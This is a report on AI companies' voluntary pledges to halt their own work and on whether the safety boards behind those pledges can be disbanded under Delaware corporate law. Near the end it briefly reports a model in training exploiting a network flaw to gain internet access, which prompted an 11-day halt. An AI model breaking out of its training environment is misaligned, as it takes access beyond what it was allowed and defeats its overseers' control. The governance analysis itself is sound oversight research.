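# AI companies' pledges to stop their own work, and whether the safety boards behind them can be disbanded

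## What is a safety board, and what would it take for one to stop a company?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have publicly promised to hold back systems that prove too dangerous, and in some cases to stop building them. A self-governance pledge is a promise that a company makes about its own conduct when no law requires it to. To keep these pledges, several companies have created safety bodies, which are teams, committees, boards or trusts whose job is to judge or limit the dangers of the company's AI. Two of the best known belong to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude and listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026. Some safety bodies can only give advice, but a few have halting power, the formal right to stop a release, a training run (the long computation that produces a model) or other work.

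At OpenAI, an internal group assesses the risks of a new model and recommends safeguards, but its objection alone cannot stop a release. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated stand-in decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and a committee of directors can intervene, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. It is less clear where an objection would go at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for such decisions to go to the board.

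### How a company is run

Stockholders own a company and elect its board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive, and the chief executive and other managers make the daily decisions. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, as are most Fortune 500 companies, according to Admincontrol's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors*. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter gives the board legal authority to manage the business. Stockholders can usually vote directors out, but they cannot run the company themselves.

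A safety body has only the powers that stockholders, directors or managers have given it, and how hard those powers are to remove depends largely on where they are written down. The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the company's founding legal document, and changing it usually takes votes of both directors and stockholders. The bylaws are internal rules that rank below the charter and are easier to change. A policy document or a blog post ranks below both. Delaware law allows a charter to move powers from the board to other people, so a company could in principle write a role for a safety body into its charter.

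Shareholders' votes normally depend on how many shares they hold, but a company can issue classes of shares with different rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, describes one special share that gives a company controlled by the founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A trust holds another special class, which carries the right to elect a majority of the directors. Neither class entitles its holder to any of the profits.

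Directors also owe fiduciary duties, which legally require them to act with care and to put the interests of the company and its stockholders ahead of their own. In a conventional Delaware company, they may consider other people's interests only as far as doing so benefits stockholders financially, according to a note by the law firm Cooley, *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Courts give directors a good deal of room to judge what will pay off over time, but directors of such a company who wanted to shelve a profitable model would still have to defend the decision as good for stockholders in the long run.

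A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose named in its charter. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI turned its commercial operations into one in October 2025.

In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company disputes, ruled on how far this changes directors' duties. Stockholders of MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, had sued over a deal that would raise two lenders' combined stake from 25% to nearly 85%. The court rejected their argument that the directors should have pursued whatever paid stockholders most. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) explains that the directors' decision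 stands if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it.

The case did not involve AI, but the same rule would protect directors who stopped a dangerous release at the stockholders' expense. It would protect directors who went ahead with the release almost as well, because the law requires them to balance competing interests without setting how much weight each one gets. The law also gives the public no claim, since under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to people merely because the company's conduct affects them.

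### Five kinds of safety body

An internal team, such as OpenAI's Preparedness team, consists of employees. OpenAI set out that team's job in the first version of its safety framework, a published document saying which AI capabilities trigger which safeguards and when the company would stop. The team was to evaluate models, forecast risks and report to a group of leaders. Employees are close to the work and hear things early, but the people whose plans they criticize can decide their careers.

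OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which receives those reports, is a management committee made up of leaders from across the company. It makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

A board committee consists of directors to whom the full board has delegated a task. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is one example, although it now belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Delaware law lets a board committee exercise nearly all of the board's authority, within limits set by the board or the bylaws. A team of employees has no comparable legal standing.

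An advisory board consists of outsiders whose advice the company may ignore. Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council had eight members and was to meet four times a year. Google shut it down a week after announcing it (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023, *How to design an AI ethics board*).

The remaining kind of safety board is a nonprofit or trust that appoints the company's directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. It has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's commercial company.

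### What a safety body may do

The kind of body is only a rough guide to its power. The powers themselves run from weak to strong.

| Power | What the holder can do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To be informed | Attend meetings, read papers, ask questions | Paul Christiano, non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial company |
| To advise | Make a recommendation that others may reject | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
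| To delay | Hold up a release until someone has dealt with a concern | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, as OpenAI described it in 2025 |
| To veto | Stop a release outright | The same committee, under a 2025 memorandum with California |
| To replace the directors | Change the people who hold authority over the company | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |

Every other power a safety board has depends on its being informed, and outside boards in particular rely on what the company chooses to share. Schuett and colleagues note that managers may withhold facts, present them selectively, send them late or bury them in long documents. A board that can meet only when the company asks it to is similarly dependent, and cannot respond to an emergency on its own initiative.

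An advisory board can influence a company even if its advice isn't legally binding. Its members can publish their objections or threaten to resign, and employees may threaten to leave too. This pressure works better on a company that fears bad publicity or badly needs its staff, and less well when the advice is secret.

Delay and veto are both forms of halting power, and OpenAI's committee has gained the power to delay. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. In its *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI then gave the committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) repeats this and contrasts the committee with the Safety Advisory Group, which only makes recommendations. A delay can last as long as a veto if the committee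 decides when a concern has been resolved, but it may be very short if management decides.

The memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025 goes further. Stokel-Walker reports that it lets the committee require changes to safety procedures and even halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds. A right to halt a release is narrower than a right to halt training, and a model can do damage inside a company before it is released.

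A contract can also give an outside board binding powers. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board that could bind its company in practice, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta's decisions about what stays up on Facebook and Instagram. It rules on posts, not on the release of AI models.

The power to replace directors ranks highest because whoever controls the board can, in time, control everything below it. This power is indirect, though. Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss the chief executive under the powers in the prospectus, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and it does not manage daily operations. To stop a release against management's wishes, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected or replace them, and the board would then have to act. Anthropic also describes the trust as an adviser to the board and the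 company's leaders. The trustees therefore hold the strongest power and one of the weakest, but have no stated right to delay or veto, the powers that rank between them. When a decision is only days away, a committee with an explicit right to delay may be more useful than a trust that can replace directors.

### How a safety body ends

The simplest way to end a safety board is for someone with authority over it to abolish it. Senior managers or directors can disband an internal body at their discretion, and Google disbanded its outside council after only a week.

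Merger or reassignment is harder to see from outside, because the task continues under another name. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, reported that Altman dismantled OpenAI's safety team and, weeks later, said he would lead a new body with the same task, the Safety and Security Committee. Whether such a change weakens oversight depends on the successor's powers, staff and independence, but either way the company can truthfully say that it still has a safety body.

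A safety board can also exist on paper but have no members or no money. A company that appoints the members can leave seats empty, and one that funds the board can delay or cut the funding. It can do either without announcing that it is abolishing the board.

Other bodies and special rights are set up to expire. A company may create a committee for a single task, or have a special right end after a fixed time or a particular event. Under Anthropic's filing, the founders' special share will end after most of the founders have left, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The filing also provides for a time when the trust's special stock no longer exists.

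Finally, a safety body can self-destruct, meaning that its members end it by resigning or by agreeing to dissolve it. At Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, nine of the eleven members of an AI ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. Any director of a Delaware company can also resign at any time without giving a reason. Resigning draws attention to a dispute, but it also removes the people most likely to object next time, and whoever controls appointments may replace them with more agreeable people.

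A safety board can also agree to give up its power. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's charter before its listing allowed the trust's special share to become ordinary stock only if both the trust and a supermajority (a required share of votes larger than half) of several classes of shares agreed. Other stockholders therefore could not use that clause against the trustees' will. But loops also presumes that the trust agreement, which is not public, contains some other way for a large majority of stockholders to dissolve the trust.

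### Four tests

How well a safety body is protected depends on who appoints it, who pays it, who can abolish it, and who can enforce its decisions.

Who appoints a board's members matters most over time. A company that picks each new member can turn a critical board into a friendly one without breaking any rule, which is why Schuett and colleagues favor boards that choose their own successors. Anthropic's trustees do this, but the founders helped choose the first ones. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." OpenAI's difficulty is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, although Kolter does not.

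Board members' pay can include shares as well as fees. Axon paid its board members directly, giving them $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting they attended. Meta funded its Oversight Board through a trust, several years in advance, so that it could not immediately cut the board's budget of $20 million a year after an unwelcome ruling. Under Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations, owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when weighing profit against the public benefit. A director with a fortune in company shares can therefore vote on a release and still count as disinterested.

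People who have no part in appointing a safety board's members may still be able to abolish it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, even though the trust elects most of the company's board. If he is right, the trust stays independent only as long as those two groups do not unite against it.

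Enforcement depends on whether anyone can go to court and what a judge could order. An outside board with a contract can sue, but Schuett and colleagues warn that the worst legal consequence for the company is liability for breach, so a rich enough company could pay damages and continue. Only stockholders can sue over the balance that a public benefit corporation must strike, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. OpenAI's memorandum is unusual because the company made its promise to a state attorney general. An internal team has no such party to enforce its decisions, and its members can appeal to the directors, go public or quit if managers overrule them.

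## What have AI companies promised about stopping their own work?

Since 2018, AI companies have publicly promised to stop dangerous work, and they have rewritten several of those promises. How useful a promise is to a safety board depends on what triggers the stop, who judges whether the trigger has occurred, who may change the text, and what happens if the company breaks the promise.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

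In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The Charter is a statement of principles, not a certificate of incorporation. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

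The clause in OpenAI's Charter is triggered by a rival's progress, so danger in OpenAI's own models would not trigger it. If every project close to AGI were reckless, the clause would require nothing of OpenAI. The Charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to AGI. It also contains no procedure for amendments and no penalty for a breach. Even so, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the clause as one way the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome, alongside a cap on shareholders' returns.

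The principles that OpenAI issued in April 2026 no longer include the promise (Euronews, 2026). Earlier that month, Altman had written that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things," and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that no one holds the ring. Unlike the promise, this answer to the danger of a race doesn't require anyone to drop out. The 2018 Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, with the promise intact.

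### Testing without a promise to stop

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They agreed to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that training produces and that make a model work), and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already available.

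None of these commitments was a promise to stop. A company could test a model, find it dangerous, release it anyway and still have kept its word about testing. The commitments set no threshold of danger, so no one could judge whether a model had crossed it. A company that broke them risked little more than embarrassment. The companies intended the commitments to last until laws covered much the same issues.

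### The first promises to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic promised to pause if a model was going to reach the next level before the matching safeguards were ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable.

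Anthropic itself decided whether the conditions for stopping had been met. Its staff tested the models, and under later versions of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision. The board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the policy, but it didn't need the trustees' consent.

The promise also had an exception, which Williams and Freund of the research organization GovAI trace through the policy's versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much broader. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass,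 a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. It would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that the pause had always been conditional in principle. Many people nonetheless understood it as binding, and in their view Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

In its notes on the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that in the policy's first year it finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area didn't design its tests around the safety margin that the policy mentioned. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The failures were small, and Anthropic disclosed them itself, but the only formal consequence was that the next version of the policy was more flexible. It doubled the interval between tests to six months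 and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement.

A company can also weaken its promise to pause without rewording it, by changing the safeguards that must be in place. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, the third of its safety levels, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, not from the few employees who might be able to steal the model. That may well be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet and a pause less likely.

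OpenAI published its first *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. It rated models from low to critical on four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would not release a model that still rated high after safeguards, or further develop one that still rated critical. The chief executive or a stand-in made these decisions, and the board could reverse them. The framework set no penalty for ignoring it.

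### The Seoul commitments

The broadest promise to stop came in May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to publish a framework explaining how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

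Each company sets its own thresholds, although the text says governments may contribute where appropriate. Each company also assesses whether its safeguards are good enough and can revise its own framework. A company could therefore avoid a stop by setting a high threshold, judging its safeguards good enough, or changing the threshold later. No outside body has authority to overrule it.

The commitments still had some effect. By early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had safety frameworks, by Williams and Freund's count, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on those frameworks when writing rules. The Seoul text contains no exception for what competitors do, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since written such exceptions into their own frameworks.

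### OpenAI makes an exception for rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its own requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks in the world had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

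The requirement to announce an adjustment is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders could tell whether OpenAI had met it, whereas OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the others. The exception could also spread between companies. If a second developer relaxes its rules because a first one did, a third could cite both as a reason to relax its own. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the risks tracked under the revised framework, so a model's ability to manipulate people could no longer trigger a stop under it.

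The framework's 2025 text directed OpenAI to halt further development of any model that reached the highest threshold, called Critical, until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at that level for the first time on September 1, 2026, in *Path to Astra*. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even on many well-defended systems, without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards and prepared to release the model.

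By then OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, a process it had begun after Astra came close to the Critical threshold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The revision may have made the rules stricter. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing costs, a considerable expense to take on voluntarily. But a company that can rewrite its rules while a model is approaching a threshold could loosen a rule it would otherwise break.

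### Anthropic drops its pause promise

Anthropic replaced its policy on February 24, 2026 with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, and made four smaller revisions by July. The table compares the last version before the rewrite with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
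| Starting point | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Anthropic may go ahead, but must publish its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risks |
| When Anthropic must delay | A model is about to reach a level whose safeguards aren't ready | A "highly capable" model falls short on safety, and either Anthropic has a significant lead or all relevant competitors have strong safety measures |
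| If a competitor is careless | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, while pressing the US government to act | The duty to match competitors' safety does not apply |
| What it promises regardless of competitors | Stricter safeguards at higher levels, subject to the exception above | At least its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, plus regular public Risk Reports |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, but the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' risks |
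| Who may change the text | The board, after consulting the trust | The same |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI progress is running at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because AI is automating the research. A model that could help a small group build a biological weapon would require strong safeguards under the policy, but it wouldn't trigger the promise to delay.

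The trust's right to approve some Risk Reports is new and potentially important, since the trustees have no general veto over releases. But the right is narrow, because Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with each new model, so a model may already be in public use when the trustees receive the report that covers it. The right also exists only in a policy that the board can rewrite after consulting the trustees.

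#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on all the leading developers together. It says that if one company paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

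Another argument is that the old policy discouraged honest assessments. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work, so the company had a reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. Two weeks before rewriting the policy, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model fell short of a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to publish a case showing how it had reduced the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the obligation, although Anthropic had already volunteered to publish sabotage risk reports on its most capable models.

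Under the new policy, Anthropic must acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. Anthropic does not have to stop work when it acknowledges such risks, but it can pause whenever it sees fit. It made this freedom more explicit in April 2026 after readers asked for clearer language.

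#### The critics' answer

Critics reply that a promise may never bind if it depends on what rivals do. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are about to build highly capable models, and one of the competitors is careless. The first duty to delay doesn't apply because Anthropic has no significant lead, and the second doesn't apply because not all of its competitors have strong safety measures. The new policy therefore doesn't require Anthropic to delay, even though a promise to pause would matter most in this kind of race. Both conditions also require clear or strong evidence about what other companies are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell.

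People also disagree about what Anthropic originally promised. In the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on LessWrong, one reader argued that Anthropic had plainly presented the old policy as unconditional. The reader wrote that if Anthropic had meant to promise a pause only if other companies made equivalent promises, it could have said so directly. The old policy's exit clause only partly answers this complaint. The old policy started from strict safeguards and let Anthropic relax them if rivals were careless, whereas the new one starts from weaker safeguards and requires more only if rivals are careful or far behind. If nobody knows what rivals are doing, the old wording therefore favors stopping, while the new wording favors going ahead.

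Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the change but came to see it more favorably. They thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to have paused, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a commitment it wouldn't follow. They still see reasons to regret the loss, because a pause would have credibly signaled that the company considered the danger serious and might have moved governments to act. They think a Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable and then defends the release would not have the same effect. They also suggest that Anthropic could have kept more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as requiring board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level.

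That suggestion exposes a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. The fear of falling behind explains why a company might refuse to promise a long pause on its own, but not why the chief executive should make the final decision in most cases, since a board vote need not take long. In practice, a safety body loses a clear standard to enforce. Under the old policy, a trustee or director could point to missing safeguards and say that the company had promised to stop. Now they must usually argue that the benefits don't justify the risks, which is a matter of opinion.

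### The White House Accord

The next joint promise came on September 29, 2026, when President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The text takes up a single page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

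1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, including any risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
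4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The Accord's fourth layer commits all six companies to having a board committee for AI safety. If the committee hears directly from the auditor, management will find it harder to hide bad news. But the Accord doesn't give the committee the power to halt work. If the committee received an alarming report and asked for repairs, the company could release the model anyway without violating the Accord. The committee might argue that it can't make sure a problem is fixed without delaying the release, but it would need authority from elsewhere to insist on a delay.

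The Accord also sets no penalty for a company that ignores it and no rule on who may dissolve the committee. Each company designates its own committee, so its board could replace the members or abolish the committee without violating the Accord. The agreement isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding," as Business Standard reported. The signatories said only that turning the measures into law might make sense "over time," according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

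The outside audits also have gaps, because the Accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single method of testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality, and one of them could hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking. A board committee that relied on a weak audit wouldn't know about the problems the audit had missed. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but her objection is sound.

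Fewer companies signed the Accord than had joined the Seoul commitments. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies had signed in Seoul. The Accord is more specific than the Seoul text about who should check a company's work, but it has no equivalent of the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous.

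The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. In principle, these meetings could help with the problem Anthropic describes, because companies that slow down together don't fall behind one another. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may also raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development, so a joint promise to pause could carry a legal risk that a single company's promise does not.

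### What the signatories have done since

OpenAI described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company now requires safety cases throughout training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model behaves as intended. OpenAI accepts that the requirement slows its releases. It has also cut live internet access for the systems that train its most advanced models.

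The same report describes a stop that began before the Accord. On September 20, a model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to gain limited internet access, and the company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room that can stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The system makes a stop easier to carry out, but it doesn't determine who may order one or when they must.

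Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have access similar to an employee's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised this before the Accord, in one of several calls that September to slow development. In October the company said it would produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). That date appears in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals the company describes as public targets, not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), which keeps a record of these goals, shows that the company was about three months early in meeting one for testing its own safeguards.

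On November 30, 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models and delaying the early training of its next one by six weeks, from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect model weights. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help research its successors. These measures go beyond anything in the Accord. Amodei said the training delay was a precaution and not a response to a particular safety or security risk.

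The delay is evidence for Anthropic's claim that it can still pause without a rule that forces it to. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news, which casts doubt on the assumption that investors will always punish caution. But six weeks is a short delay, and a single day's share price is weak evidence of how stockholders would react to a long one.

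Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still regards stopping AI development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable," but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This condition is much harder to meet than the one in Anthropic's 2023 promise, and Anthropic would again decide whether it had been met. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even the standard Anthropic wants the industry to copy "woefully inadequate," and notes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. Amodei says he hopes to formalize the new measures over time, but for now they are voluntary and Anthropic can change them on its own.

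## Who can legally abolish a safety board?

Anthropic can reverse its recent pause without outside approval. Many safety boards can likewise be dissolved by the people they are supposed to restrain. How many of those people must agree, and whether an outsider must agree too, depends mainly on the document that protects the board.

Delaware law governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, including the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Section 141(a) of the state's General Corporation Law gives directors the authority to manage a company, and section 141(c) lets them delegate it to a committee. The Delaware Code's *Board of directors* section has no separate procedure for ending a committee, but directors who created one by resolution can normally dissolve it the same way. California law is more explicit. Under the California Corporations Code's *Section 311*, committees serve "at the pleasure of the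 board," and a sample bylaw for Delaware companies in Law Insider's *Committees of the Board of Directors Clause Samples* has almost the same wording.

### A committee of three on a board of seven

Suppose an AI company has seven directors, and three of them form a safety committee that can delay model releases. The other four want to abolish the committee. The table shows whose agreement they need under each form of protection, starting with the weakest.

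| What protects the committee | Who must agree to abolish it |
| --- | --- |
| Management decision | The chief executive |
| Board resolution | Four directors, if all seven attend |
| Bylaw | Four directors, if the charter lets the board amend bylaws, or stockholders with a majority of the votes |
| Charter provision with a class vote | Four directors, holders of a majority of the voting shares, and holders of a majority of the protected class |
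| Contract | Four directors and the other party to the contract |
| Trust that holds the protected class | Four directors, holders of a majority of the voting shares, and the trustees, unless the trust agreement lets someone overrule them |
| Agreement with a public authority | Four directors and the authority |

This order is approximate. A contract, for example, can be harder to escape than a charter, even though it doesn't outrank one, because the other party doesn't answer to the company. A nonprofit such as the OpenAI Foundation has no stockholders, so stockholder votes don't apply to it.

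#### Decisions and resolutions

If the three directors review new models only because the chief executive asked them to, the board has given them no authority as a committee, and the chief executive can stop asking.

A safety committee created by board resolution has real authority but little security. On a board of seven, the four directors outside a three-member committee can outvote its members and abolish it. A quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, is four directors, and if only four attend, three votes are enough. The bylaws may lower the quorum to a third of the board, which here means three directors, so two votes could end the committee. Its members have one small protection, which is that the board can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing, so a single objector can force the others to meet.

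#### Bylaws

A bylaw outranks a resolution, so the board can't abolish a committee established in the bylaws by resolution alone. But many charters let directors amend the bylaws, and then four of seven directors can delete the committee's bylaw at one meeting. To prevent this, the bylaws could require six of the seven directors to approve any change to the committee or its bylaw. If three directors sit on the committee, at least two of them would then have to agree.

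The stockholders can still amend the bylaws without the directors' approval. In 2004 Conrad Black used this power at Hollinger International, the newspaper company that owned *The Daily Telegraph*. He controlled it through a holding company that had 72.8% of the votes but only 30.3% of the equity. When he secretly arranged to sell the holding company, the other directors formed a committee without him to protect Hollinger's interests. Within five days, Black had the holding company amend the bylaws and dissolve the committee, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Black, et al. v. Hollinger, et al* (2005).

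In *Hollinger International v. Black*, the Court of Chancery rejected the argument that only directors may eliminate a committee they created. It still struck down Black's bylaw amendments, because he had used them to complete a series of breaches of contract and of his duties to the company. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision. The Court of Chancery contrasted Black with a majority stockholder in an earlier case that had imposed very strict bylaws to protect its own voting power but had done nothing wrong. A founder who dissolved a safety committee after an honest disagreement about risk would probably have a better defense than Black.

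Bylaws can make it harder for directors to dissolve a committee, but not for stockholders to vote its members off the board. By default, holders of a majority of the shares can remove a director. Nutrisystem, a weight-loss company, had a bylaw that required two-thirds, and the Delaware Court of Chancery found that the bylaw conflicted with state law. As Zeberkiewicz and Norman (2017) explain in *Frechter v. Zier*, a bylaw cannot impose that requirement on its own.

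#### The charter

A charter provision is stronger because, under section 242 of the General Corporation Law, the board must propose any change to it and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares must approve it. If the charter requires a supermajority for some decision, removing that requirement takes the same supermajority.

A charter can also require a class vote. If an outside safety organization holds a special class of shares, and that class must approve any change to the committee, the organization could keep the committee even if every director and every other stockholder wanted to end it. The charter needs to grant this vote expressly, because Section 242 gives a class its own vote mainly when an amendment would harm the rights attached to its shares, and abolishing a committee might not do that.

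Delaware law also lets a charter give some directors more votes than others. If each of the three committee members had two votes on any proposal to dissolve the committee, they would hold six of the ten votes and could outvote the other four directors.

#### Contracts

Until recently, it was doubtful that a contract could protect a board committee. The investment bank Moelis & Company had an agreement with its founder that required his approval for a wide range of board decisions and set terms on who sat on the board's committees. In a February 2024 opinion, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that both sets of terms were invalid. It said the approval rights were so broad that they turned the directors into advisers.

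Delaware's legislature then amended section 122 of the General Corporation Law to authorize agreements of this kind with stockholders, though not retroactively. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling because the stockholder who challenged the agreement had waited nine years to sue, as Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) report in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*. The court found that the company could lawfully have put the agreement's terms in its charter, but didn't decide whether they had been properly adopted.

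A company could therefore now sign a contract to keep its safety committee. An outside organization that signed it would have a stronger legal position if it held at least some shares. The four directors might still break the contract. The other party would then have to ask a judge to restore the committee, since money would be a poor substitute. It would also need to sue quickly, because the rule against unreasonable delay that defeated the challenge to Moelis could defeat its claim too.

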